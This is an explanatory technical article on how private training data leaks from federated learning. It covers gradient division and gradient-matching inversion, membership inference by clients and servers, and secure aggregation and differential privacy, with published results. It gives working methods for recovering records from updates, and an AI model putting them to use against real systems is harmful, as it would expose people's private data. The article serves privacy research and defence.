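# Attacks that extract training data from federated learning, and the insider access they need

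## What federated learning shares and who can see it

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that many devices or institutions hold, without collecting that data in one place. A central server sends the current model to each participating device or institution, called a client. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back the resulting change, called an update. The server then combines the updates into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Their main example was phones. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages.

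Hospitals have since taken up the idea for patient records that they cannot easily pool. A typical round involves hundreds to thousands of clients when the clients are phones, but only five to ten when they are institutions, according to *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of privacy attacks and defences by Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024).

The privacy argument for federated learning is data minimisation, the principle of collecting only what a task needs. The records stay where they are, and the server can discard each update after applying it. McMahan and colleagues also cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that an update can't contain more information than the data it was computed from. This guarantees little privacy, because an update can hold far less information than a phone's whole photo library and still hold one of the photos.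 *Communication-Efficient Learning* acknowledges that clients must still place some trust in the server, and the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) says that the basic method has no formal guarantee of privacy.

### One round of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters and written together as $w$. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on given records. The gradient of the loss is a list showing how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, with one entry per parameter. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction.

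McMahan and colleagues describe two ways to spread this work over clients. In the simpler one, FedSGD, round $t$ begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ records, computes the average gradient $g_k$ over all of them and sends it back. The server weights each gradient by the client's share of the $n$ records in the round and takes one step:

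$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Taking one step per round is slow when every round has to wait for phones to charge and connect to Wi-Fi.

In FedAvg, the client does more of the computation. It splits its records into batches of size $B$, takes one step per batch, and goes through its whole dataset $E$ times. A client with 600 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps. Each client then sends its new parameters or, equivalently, their difference from $w_t$, and the server averages what it receives, again weighting by record counts. FedSGD is the special case with one pass and one batch containing all the client's records. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than ordinary synchronised gradient descent.

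With no further protection, the server receives each client's update separately and has the exact model from which the client started. Under FedSGD, the server has a true gradient at known weights. Under FedAvg, it has the weights from before and after local training but not the steps in between, which Zhao and colleagues say helps privacy somewhat. Averaging the updates does not require identifying their senders, so McMahan and colleagues suggest that clients could send them through an anonymity network such as Tor. This would hide the sender's address but not the update's contents.

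A client sees only its own records, its own update, and the shared model at the start of each round it joins. Two consecutive versions of the shared model differ by the combined update of everyone in that round, so a client that has both versions can subtract its own contribution to get the combined contribution of the others. If the federation has only two hospitals, each can work out the other's contribution this way.

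People outside the training system get at most the finished model, either as a file on a device or as a service that answers queries.

### Why an update contains data

In the simplest case, a gradient reveals a client's data without any calculation. Suppose a language model has one parameter for each word in its vocabulary, and each parameter is used only when the client has typed that word. The gradient for every other word's parameter is exactly zero, so the non-zero entries show which words the client typed. McMahan and colleagues mention this in a footnote to the paper that introduced federated learning.

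Images, medical measurements and other numerical records leak through a slightly less obvious route. Many networks contain fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Such a layer takes a vector $x$ and computes $z = Wx + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of biases. Its $i$-th output (the $i$-th "neuron") is

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j + b_i$$

Take a single record and let $L$ be its loss. Raising the bias $b_i$ by a tiny amount raises $z_i$ by the same amount, so the loss responds to the bias exactly as it responds to $z_i$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a tiny amount raises $z_i$ by $x_j$ times as much. Hence

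$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, x_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\, x_j$$

Each row of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by that row's bias gradient. The client sends both gradients, so anyone who can read the update can recover the input by dividing a row by its bias gradient.

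Suppose the input is (2, 5) and the bias gradient of the first neuron is 0.3. The weight gradients in that row are then 0.6 and 1.5. An attacker who reads these three numbers can recover the input by dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient, since 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and 1.5 / 0.3 = 5. If the second neuron has bias gradient −0.1, its weight gradients are −0.2 and −0.5, and the same division gives (2, 5) again. The gradients of a layer with a thousand neurons can contain a thousand copies of the input, each scaled by that neuron's bias gradient.

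The attacker doesn't need the record's label, the loss function or anything that comes after the layer, because none of these enters the division. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that the input to a fully connected layer can be recovered this way whatever the rest of the network looks like. Some neurons have a bias gradient of zero for a given record, and the attacker can't use them because the division would be zero by zero. The attacker needs only one neuron with a nonzero bias gradient, a condition that *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2024) explains.

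However, the division returns only the input to that layer. That input is the record itself if the layer comes first in the network; otherwise, it is the output of earlier layers. Convolutional layers, the usual first stage for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so each weight's gradient sums contributions from many patches. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) attributes the exact solution for fully connected layers to the absence of this sharing. *ARES* (2026) derives that when a client trains on a batch, the division gives a weighted average of the batch's inputs.

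FedAvg on its own does not prevent the leak. If a client has one record $x$ and takes many plain gradient steps on it, each step changes a first-layer row by $cx$ and the matching bias by $c$, where $c$ can differ between steps. Dividing the row's total change by the bias's total change therefore still recovers $x$, unless the steps cancel out.

### Encryption in transit and secure aggregation

Clients normally encrypt their updates in transit to the server. Someone listening on the network sees only ciphertext, so they cannot extract training data from the updates or alter them undetected. But the server holds the key and has to decrypt the updates to average them. Once it does, an administrator of the server, or an intruder who has broken into it, can read them.

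The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that gives the server that sum without revealing the individual updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the server adds the masked updates together.

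In this example, three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 31, clients 1 and 3 share 58, and clients 2 and 3 share 20.

- Client 1 adds both of its masks and sends 4 + 31 + 58 = 93.
- Client 2 subtracts the mask it shares with client 1, adds the one it shares with client 3, and sends 7 − 31 + 20 = −4, which is 96 modulo 100.
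- Client 3 subtracts both and sends 1 − 58 − 20 = −77, which is 23.

The server adds 93, 96 and 23 to get 212 and keeps the last two digits, 12, which equals 4 + 7 + 1. It learns nothing about client 1's value from the 93 alone, because client 1 could have started from any value between 0 and 99 and reached 93 with an equally likely pair of masks. A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own mask. So each pair of clients agrees on one short secret, and both expand it into the same long string of random-looking numbers.

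Most of the protocol's complexity comes from handling phones that lose their connection, which happens often. If client 3 disappears after the masks are set, the server adds 93 and 96 and gets 89 (modulo 100) instead of the correct 11, because the two masks involving client 3 don't cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its masking secrets into shares and give one to every other client, so that a large enough group of remaining clients can rebuild the masks of one that has dropped out.

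That repair creates a new vulnerability. The server could report client 3 as missing when its message had arrived late, or even on time, then collect the shares and remove the masks from a real update. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private random mask and splits it into shares as well. For each client, the server may ask the survivors for shares of either the pairwise masks or the private mask, and honest survivors never release both. They release shares of the pairwise masks if the client dropped out, and shares of the private mask if the client's value is in the sum. Either way, one layer of masking stays on the client's update.

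The survivors can only keep to this rule if enough of them agree, and how many depends on what the server might do. More than half of the clients are enough if the server follows the protocol. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who has dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. The 2016 analysis assumes that the clients themselves are always honest. It also leaves the protocol open to one active attack. Phones have no independent way of recognising one another, so the server relays the public keys they use to set up shared secrets, and it could substitute its own. Bonawitz and colleagues judged this risk tolerable, partly because the code for that step is small enough to audit.

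When all of this works, the server still gets the exact sum. In the typed-words example, the sum reveals that at least one client in the round typed a certain word, but the server can no longer identify which client.

### Differential privacy

An exact sum of updates can still reveal information about an individual, and so can a finished model. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) and its American partners, therefore distinguishes input privacy from output privacy. *Input privacy* means keeping the updates hidden during training, which secure aggregation provides. *Output privacy* means limiting what the result reveals to anyone who has it, and the standard tool for this is differential privacy.

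Its definition compares two worlds. Let $D$ be the data of all clients and $D'$ the same data with every record of one client added or removed. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

Suppose a result has a 10% chance of appearing when a particular person does not take part. Taking part can raise that chance to at most about 11% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 27% with $\varepsilon = 1$, while $\varepsilon = 10$ allows any chance up to 100%. The $\delta$ term is a small allowance for rare results that exceed this limit. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so it also limits how much a person's absence can raise the chance of a result. Earlier work often let $D$ and $D'$ differ by a single record, which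 gives a weaker guarantee because one phone may hold thousands of records from the same person.

Federated training can achieve a differential privacy guarantee by clipping updates and adding noise. *Belt and Braces* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of differential privacy in federated learning, describes the usual sequence: sample a group of clients, clip each update, average the clipped updates, and add random noise. Clipping shrinks any update whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while shorter updates pass unchanged. No client can then move the sum of the updates by more than 1. Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve whose spread is proportional to the limit, can therefore mask any one client's contribution. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise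 would be enough, because a single client could send an arbitrarily large update. The limit is hard to choose because a low one distorts the training and a high one requires more noise.

Two properties make the definition practical. The guarantee holds for anything that anyone later computes from the noisy result without going back to the data. The operator (the organisation that runs the server) can also track how privacy losses accumulate over rounds, so a stated $\varepsilon$ can cover a whole training run.

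The definition leaves open who adds the noise, and for a client worried about insiders that matters as much as the size of $\varepsilon$.

With *central* noise, the server receives the real updates, sums them and adds noise before releasing anything. This protects against users of the model and other clients, but the client has to trust the operator to add the noise, not to look at the updates first, and to keep intruders out. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that differential privacy gives no protection if somebody hacks the server that holds the sensitive data, because it covers only the output.

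With *local* noise, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before it sends anything, so it has to trust only the software on its own device. This makes the total less accurate. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 100 is enough to hide one client. If 10,000 clients each add that much independently, their noise partly cancels, but the sum still has noise with a standard deviation of 10,000, a hundred times what a trusted server would have added once. NIST gives the example of Apple's emoji statistics, which use local noise and are informative only for the most popular emojis. According to *Advances and Open Problems*, Snap used up to a billion reports to train a spam classifier with local noise.

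*Distributed* noise is meant to match the accuracy of the first arrangement without requiring clients to trust the server. In the same example, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise from 10,000 clients sums to a standard deviation of 100. One client's noise hardly hides its update, so the clients send their noisy updates through secure aggregation and the server sees only the total. Each client then has to trust the aggregation protocol, and also that enough other clients exist and add their share of the noise.

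### Who the attacker is

Attackers on such a system have different goals. Reconstruction means recovering a training record, exactly or approximately. Membership inference means deciding whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data, which is harmful if the model came from, say, a cancer clinic. Property inference means learning a fact about a client's data that the model was not meant to capture. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) gives the example of detecting when a particular person first appears in the photos used to train a gender classifier.

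How far an attacker gets depends first on where in the system it sits.

| Attacker | What it can observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model user | The finished model, as a file or through queries | Nothing in training |
| Eavesdropper | Traffic between clients and server, unreadable if encrypted | Nothing |
| Client | The shared model in each round it joins, plus its own data and update | Its own data and update |
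| Passive server | Every version of the model, and every update (only the sum under secure aggregation) | Nothing; it follows the protocol |
| Active server | The same as the passive server | The model it sends out, the choice of clients, the messages it relays |
| Single employee | Whatever the job exposes | Whatever the job permits |

The middle column is *access* and the right-hand one is *control*. *Knowledge* is separate from both and covers non-public information such as the number of records in a batch, their labels, or similar data to practise on. Papers on attacks often differ mainly in how much knowledge they assume, which is easy to miss. Dividing gradients requires access to one client's update, no control and very little knowledge. The attacker can even work out whether the update came from a single record, because the division then gives the same input for every neuron. With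 a batch, each neuron weights the records differently, so the results generally disagree.

Lyu and colleagues divide attackers into insiders (the server and the clients) and outsiders (eavesdroppers on the channel between them and users of the final model). They consider insider attacks generally stronger, because a place inside the system strictly adds to what an attacker can do, so their survey concentrates on insiders. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) make the same division in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, with eavesdroppers as their example of outsiders. They rank the server above the clients because it observes each client's model and can manipulate the combined model. A client sees only the combined model, so it has trouble telling which other client a record came from unless it has extra information. Eavesdroppers can read intercepted messages but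 not modify them.

Both surveys also separate passive attackers, who follow the protocol and analyse what they receive, from active ones, who deviate from it. Lyu and colleagues assume that a passive attacker observes only aggregated gradients and never those of another honest participant. This assumption fits a curious client but not a curious server in the basic scheme, because that server receives every update separately. A reader who applied it to the server would badly underestimate what the operator can see.

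Each survey also treats the server as one actor, although a company is many people with different permissions. *Advances and Open Problems* is more useful here because it separates some of these roles. It counts anyone with root access (full administrative control) to the machine as a server attacker, whether they were given that access or broke in. It lists engineers and analysts separately, as people who receive models from the system. An analyst may hold a series of intermediate models from training runs with different settings. That is more than any customer gets and much less than the server's administrator can reach. The system's designers choose how much of this the analyst receives.

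## Detecting whether a record was used in training

Membership inference can reveal where a record came from, but not its contents, which the attacker already has. In *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service*, Truex, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe an employer who enters a job applicant's health details into a cancer centre's prediction service. The result suggests that the applicant was a patient there, and the employer hires somebody else.

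In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) ran this attack from outside the training system, as a client, and as the server. Their models are small by current standards, and newer attacks outperform theirs. But they tested all three positions on the same datasets, which most attack papers don't do.

### Loss, gradients and the history of the model

A low loss on a record is weak evidence that it was used in training. Training reduces the loss on the records it uses, but a typical, easy record gets a low loss from any decent model. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also compute the gradient of the loss for that record. Training adjusts the parameters until the gradients on its own records are close to zero, but it does not directly reduce the gradients of other records. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments on shopping records, the gradients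 of training records shrank as training went on, while those of other records did not.

The attack feeds both signals, along with the model's output, its intermediate values and the record's correct label, into a second neural network that estimates the probability that the record was used in training. The gradients helped most against DenseNet, an image classifier that labels 82% of new pictures correctly. An attacker using only DenseNet's outputs was right 67.7% of the time, according to the results table (the paper's introduction gives 54.5%). With gradients, the attacker was right 74.3% of the time.

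Seeing several versions of the model helps an attacker because they can track how the loss on a record changed during training. Suppose two photos both have a loss of 0.2 in the finished model. One had a loss of 0.3 early in training and was simply easy. The other started at 2.8, and most photos that hard still have a loss of about 2 at the end unless the model trained on them. The second photo is therefore more likely to have been used in training, which an attacker could not tell from the finished model alone.

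Late versions of the model are more useful than early ones. In one experiment, a server that used five versions from the first 25 epochs (passes through the training data) was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% when it used five versions spread between epochs 100 and 300. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the model first learning features common to the whole dataset and only later fitting the unusual records.

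### Accuracy by position

Nasr and colleagues used three datasets. CIFAR-100 has 60,000 small images in 100 classes, Purchase100 has 197,324 shopping histories, and Texas100 has 67,330 hospital discharge records with diagnoses and procedures. The federated experiments had four participants. Half of the records in each test had been used in training, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

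| Attacker | CIFAR-100, AlexNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Texas100 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, queries only | 74.2% | 67.7% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Outsider with the model file | 75.1% | 74.3% | 68.3% | 73.4% |
| Passive client | 73.1% | 72.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Active client | 76.3% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Passive server | 85.1% | 79.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
| Active server, strongest attack | 92.1% | 87.3% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

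The outsider rows can't be ranked against the federated rows because the attacks targeted different models. The outsiders attacked models trained in the ordinary way on one pool of data, while the client attacked an average over several participants, which dilutes each record's influence. This is why the passive client does worse in every column than an outsider with the model file, even though the client ends up with that file too. Within the federated rows, the server consistently does better than a client in the same mode, and active attackers do better than passive ones.

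A client's attack also becomes less accurate as the number of participants grows. For AlexNet, accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. Secure aggregation would bring a passive server closer to a client's position by hiding individual updates, though Nasr and colleagues did not test this.

The attacker in Nasr and colleagues' experiments also had a lot of auxiliary data. To train the attack network on CIFAR-100, it used 15,000 known members out of a participant's 30,000 records, plus 5,000 known non-members. For the other two datasets, it also knew half of the participant's records. A real attacker would rarely have half of a hospital's patient list, for example. Nasr and colleagues also built a version that needs no labelled members, only a pool of records that includes some members. It sorts the pool into two groups and labels the group with smaller gradients as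 members. Against finished models, it did almost as well, with 75.0% on AlexNet and 66.3% on Texas100, but they did not report results for this version in the federated attacks.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Ordinary training moves the parameters $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss. The active attacker picks a target record $x$ and moves them the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\, \frac{\partial L_x}{\partial w}$$

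Here $L_x$ is the loss on the target $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the push. Suppose the push raises the loss on $x$ from 0.4 to 1.5. If a client holds $x$, the record now contributes a large error to that client's training, and the training quickly brings the loss back down. If no client holds $x$, the loss stays high or drifts. The attacker repeats the push every round and watches which targets' losses fall again. Nasr and colleagues did this for 100 members and 100 non-members at once.

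A client that tries this can only upload altered parameters, which the server averages with everyone else's. The server can put the altered parameters directly into the model it sends out. It can also isolate a client by withholding the other participants' contributions, so that the client's model trains only on that client's data and fits it more closely. The last row of the table combines these two methods. Both require control over the training system, so an employee who can only read the server's files is limited to the passive attack.

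Newer active attacks do better. On Texas100, with the records split at random among clients, *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports 64.3% for a passive attack, 82.6% for one that raises the loss, and 89.7% for its own method of manipulating the training.

### Why average accuracy misleads

All of these figures are averages over equal numbers of members and non-members, but a real attacker usually has a long list of candidates, few of whom took part.

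Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. An attack that is right 80% of the time about both members and non-members flags 80 members and 1,980 of the 9,900 non-members, so 96% of its accusations are false. Another attack finds only 10% of members but has a false-alarm rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) of 0.1%. It flags 10 members and about 10 non-members, so half of its accusations are correct. This second attack is the one that exposes people, even though it would score only 55% on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing scores 50%.

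Very different attacks can also have the same accuracy. An attack with 85% accuracy could find 70% of members with no false alarms, or find all of them but wrongly flag 30% of non-members. Recent papers therefore also measure how many members an attack finds at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Another common measure is the AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. It doesn't depend on a threshold, but it still averages over all false-alarm rates.

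### Results from 2026

In a genomics challenge that NIST ran in 2025, four clients trained models on soybean records that each contained 125,767 gene variants. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes an attack by a server that queries each client's model and colludes with one client, so it knows which records that client trained on. For each of 73 records, the attacker had to name the client that held it or say that none did. Guessing would get about 26% right. The attack got 53% right when clients added no noise, 38% with weak noise ($\varepsilon = 200$) and 25% with stronger noise ($\varepsilon = 10$).

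Weak noise seems to remove about half of the attack's advantage over guessing. But Bertoli also measured detection on the colluding client's data, allowing at most one false alarm among 103 non-members. The attack found 6 of the 13 members when no noise was added and 4 when weak noise was added. A simpler test based on the loss found 12 without noise and none with weak noise, so a defender who tried only that test would have thought weak noise was sufficient. With $\varepsilon = 10$, neither method found any members.

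These numbers are so small that finding one more member shifts the rate by almost 8 percentage points. The attack was also trained on labelled records from the same client it was tested on, and 100 local epochs made the models memorise more than they would in a normal deployment. In a simulation of ordinary federated training, the model's accuracy was about 93% without noise and 83 to 85% at $\varepsilon = 200$ with one or five local epochs. The noise that stopped the attack also left the model of little use, with accuracy between 16% and 47% at $\varepsilon = 10$ on a task with four classes.

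In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks that follow the model over many rounds, using ten clients and CIFAR-100 images. Without a defence, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. When two clients trained with clipping and noise, the average AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.57, but the strongest attack still reached 0.81.

Language models seemed harder to attack at first. Federated fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and needs few passes over the data, so an attacker has little training history to follow. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried older attacks on the openly available models Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Five of these attacks, which rely on the loss, gradient direction or comparisons between clients, had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.58.

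Their own attack uses the algebra of a single gradient and doesn't need the history. In a linear layer, every row of the weight gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch. If a batch has the two inputs (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the third entry of any weighted sum equals twice the first plus the second. The server receives only the gradient rows, say (2, 1, 5) and (1, −1, 1), but it can work out this rule from them. The server then runs a candidate text through the model to get the vector that would enter the layer. The vector (0, 1, 1) fits the rule, but (1, 1, 5) doesn't, so a text that produces (1, 1, 5) was not in the batch.

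A non-member such as (1, 1, 3) would fit by coincidence. That happens easily in three dimensions but very rarely in Llama3-8B's 4,096, provided the batch has far fewer inputs than the layer has dimensions. Deng and colleagues report accuracy near 100% in most settings with batches of 16 texts. The server needs one client's gradient from one round and the exact candidate text, but it doesn't need known members or similar data to practise on.

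Secure aggregation might not stop this test. The sum of several clients' gradients is still built from their inputs, so the same algebra applies until the inputs outnumber the layer's dimensions. If the test works on the sum, the server would learn that some client in the round had the text, but not which one.

### Which member holds the record

An outsider may establish that a patient's record was in the training data of a group of hospitals, but any one hospital can say that the record belonged to another. Truex and colleagues call this uncertainty plausible deniability. The protection is weaker against a fellow member, because each member knows its own records.

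Suppose an outsider knows that one of two equally large hospitals holds a patient's record, but not which one. The outsider gives each hospital a probability of one half. If hospital A checks its own files and doesn't find the patient, it knows that the record is at hospital B. With ten hospitals, the outsider gives each a probability of one tenth, and hospital A can raise this only to one ninth for each of the others by ruling itself out. If nine of the ten share the results of checking their files and none has the record, they can be certain that it is at the tenth.

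This assumes that the membership test was right. If only 80% of its positive results are correct, hospital A's confidence about hospital B is 80% in the pair and about 9% per hospital in the group of ten. Hospitals also differ, so if only one of the other nine treats children, hospital A can immediately link a child's record to it.

Truex and colleagues tested an attack by a member that could do more than rule itself out. Three parties each trained a decision tree (a model made of a sequence of yes-or-no questions) on their own data, then shared their predictions for each query and averaged them. An outsider saw only the average, but a member saw each party's prediction and could look for the one that fitted the target suspiciously well. Guessing between the other two parties would be right half the time. The member named the right party with 73% precision on census records and 68% on pictures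 of handwritten digits.

An outsider's precision on the same datasets was 55% and 57%, but the outsider had a different task, which was to determine whether the record was in the training data at all. The parties also shared predictions rather than updates, so the figures do not apply directly to federated training with a server. The attack worked better when the parties' data differed more, which is a problem because organisations with different data have the most to gain from collaborating.

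A server that receives separate updates doesn't need to use elimination. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) calls the server's version of the attack "source inference" and describes it as effective even if the server doesn't interfere with training.

### Google's planted phrases

The best evidence on outsider attacks against a real deployment comes from Google's phone keyboard. In *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data*, Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues (2020) trained a next-word model on Spanish-language phones and planted phrases in the training data to see whether the model would reproduce them. Training took about three weeks and 2,000 rounds, each of which combined clipped updates from 20,000 devices and added central noise. The team treated the server as trusted and studied only what somebody with the finished model could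 extract.

Researchers invented 27 phrases of five random words, such as "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos", and planted them through 189 simulated devices that trained alongside real phones. Each phrase appeared on one, four or 16 devices. Each simulated device held 200 sentences, of which 1, 14 or all 200 were copies of its phrase. The simulated devices were always available, so each took part in training about 1,150 times, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone.

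To extract a phrase, the researchers gave the model the first two words and checked whether the right ending was among its five most likely continuations. The table shows how often each phrase occurred in training and how many of the three phrases in each group the researchers recovered.

| Devices sharing the phrase | 1 copy per device | 14 copies per device | 200 copies per device |
|---|---|---|---|
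| 1 | 1,150 times: 0 of 3 | 16,100 times: 0 of 3 | 230,000 times: 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 4,600 times: 0 of 3 | 64,400 times: 1 of 3 | 920,000 times: 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 18,400 times: 0 of 3 | 257,600 times: 3 of 3 | 3,680,000 times: 3 of 3 |

The lowest count at which they recovered anything was 64,400 occurrences over four devices, and they recovered every phrase at 257,600 over sixteen. But there is no single threshold, since they recovered nothing from 230,000 occurrences on one device or from 920,000 on four. The number of devices seems to matter more than the number of copies. Clipping is a likely reason, because it limits a device's influence however many copies it holds.

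So an outsider who knows the start of a phrase that only one person types has very little chance of getting the rest from this model by this method. The result applies to federated learning with clipping and noise, not to federated learning alone. It comes from one run with three phrases per group. Ramaswamy and colleagues also note that a cleverer attacker might inspect the parameters directly.

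In a second test in the same experiment, the researchers ranked each planted ending against two million random ones by the probability the model assigned it. One phrase, which appeared 14 times on a single device, ranked about 1,600th. A phrase the model had never trained on would rank that high less than once in a thousand tries, and the chance that any of the nine single-device phrases would do so by luck is under 1%. The model didn't reproduce the phrase, but an attacker who already suspected the exact wording would have had some evidence that it was in the training data.

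Random words may also poorly represent what people type. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that tests with planted phrases probably underestimate memorisation of real text. It also found that federated language models memorise text across clients, though less than within a single client.

Google had no formal differential privacy guarantee in 2020. With an estimated four million phones, the noise added during training would have given $\varepsilon = 5.36$ if the server had sampled phones uniformly at random. Phones connect only when they are idle and charging, so the team could not verify that sampling was uniform and claimed no value for $\varepsilon$. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google launched a Spanish keyboard model with a formal guarantee in February 2022. By mid-2023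 the company required differential privacy for all new keyboard language models.

According to Zhang and colleagues, anyone with the keyboard app can get the final model, while engineers with approved access can open the combined model after every round. These engineers don't see individual updates, but they have the kind of version history that made Nasr and colleagues' attacks more accurate. The noise the server adds in each round limits what they can learn from that history.

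## Reconstructing images from one client's update

A membership test needs a candidate record, but a server that receives each client's update separately can sometimes recover a training record without one. In this passive attack, the server sends out the unmodified model, keeps a copy of one client's update and analyses it afterwards. The client can't detect this, because the analysis can run on another computer at any later date. An employee who can read stored updates and the matching version of the model has enough access to attempt it.

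If the client trained on one record and the network begins with a fully connected layer, the server only has to divide a row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient to recover the record. But networks for photos usually begin with convolutions, and clients usually train on batches. Researchers have attacked these harder cases by searching for data that would produce the same gradient, or by solving equations for the data.

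### Searching for an image with the same gradient

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the search method in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The server knows the parameters $w$ from which the client started, so it can compute the gradient that any image would have produced. It looks for an image $x$ and a label $y$ whose gradient is as close as possible to $g$, the gradient the client sent:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla_w L(x,y),\; g\big)$$

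Here $L$ is the loss and $d$ measures the distance between two gradients. The search runs as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise and pick a random label.
2. Compute the gradient that this image and label would produce.
3. Measure its distance from $g$.
4. Work out how the distance would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and move every pixel a little in the direction that reduces it. Adjust the label in the same way.
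5. Go back to step 2 and repeat, often thousands of times.

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters, while this search does the reverse.

A model with a single parameter shows how the attack works. Let $w = 1$ and let the loss be $(wx)^2/2$, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is $wx^2 = x^2$. The client's input is 3, so it sends a gradient of 9. The server first guesses 2, which gives 4. That is too low, so it moves to 2.4 (5.76), then to 2.71 (7.34), and eventually settles at 3. If it had started at −2, it would have settled at −3, which also gives 9. A real gradient has millions of entries, so far fewer wrong inputs match it, but a good match still doesn't prove that the image is right.

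Step 4 requires differentiating a gradient, so the search takes a lot of computation (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021, *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*). For example, Bouros and Liavas (2026) ran each attack for 25,000 steps in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*.

Zhu and colleagues recovered images almost pixel for pixel from batches of up to eight, according to *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025). Their public code attacked simple, shallow networks. A year later, Geiping and colleagues changed the objective in two ways:

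$$\min_{x}\; 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(x,y),\, g\rangle}{\|\nabla_w L(x,y)\|\;\|g\|} + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is small for most photos and large for noise, so it steers the search towards images that look natural. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does this. With these changes, the attack worked on larger photos and on ResNets, a family of deep convolutional networks.

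The core method has barely changed since. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Hoseini and colleagues, 2025) argues that later improvements came mostly from giving the attacker more information or an easier target.

### How a batch mixes its records

A client that trains on a batch sends the average of the records' gradients. If the batch contains the records (2, 5) and (4, 1), and they contribute 0.3 and 0.1 to a neuron's bias gradient, that gradient is 0.4. The neuron's weight gradients are 0.3 × (2, 5) + 0.1 × (4, 1) = (1.0, 1.6). Dividing them by the bias gradient gives (2.5, 4), which is neither record. At a second neuron, where the contributions are 0.3 and −0.1, the same division gives (1, 7), which is also neither record.

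Both results lie on the straight line through the two records. In general, dividing row $i$ by its bias gradient gives

$$u_i = \sum_m \alpha_{im}\, x_m, \qquad \sum_m \alpha_{im} = 1$$

where $x_m$ is the $m$-th record and the weights $\alpha_{im}$ can be negative. More neurons give the server more points on the same line, but they don't tell it which two points are the records. With 16 records, the line becomes a flat 15-dimensional surface.

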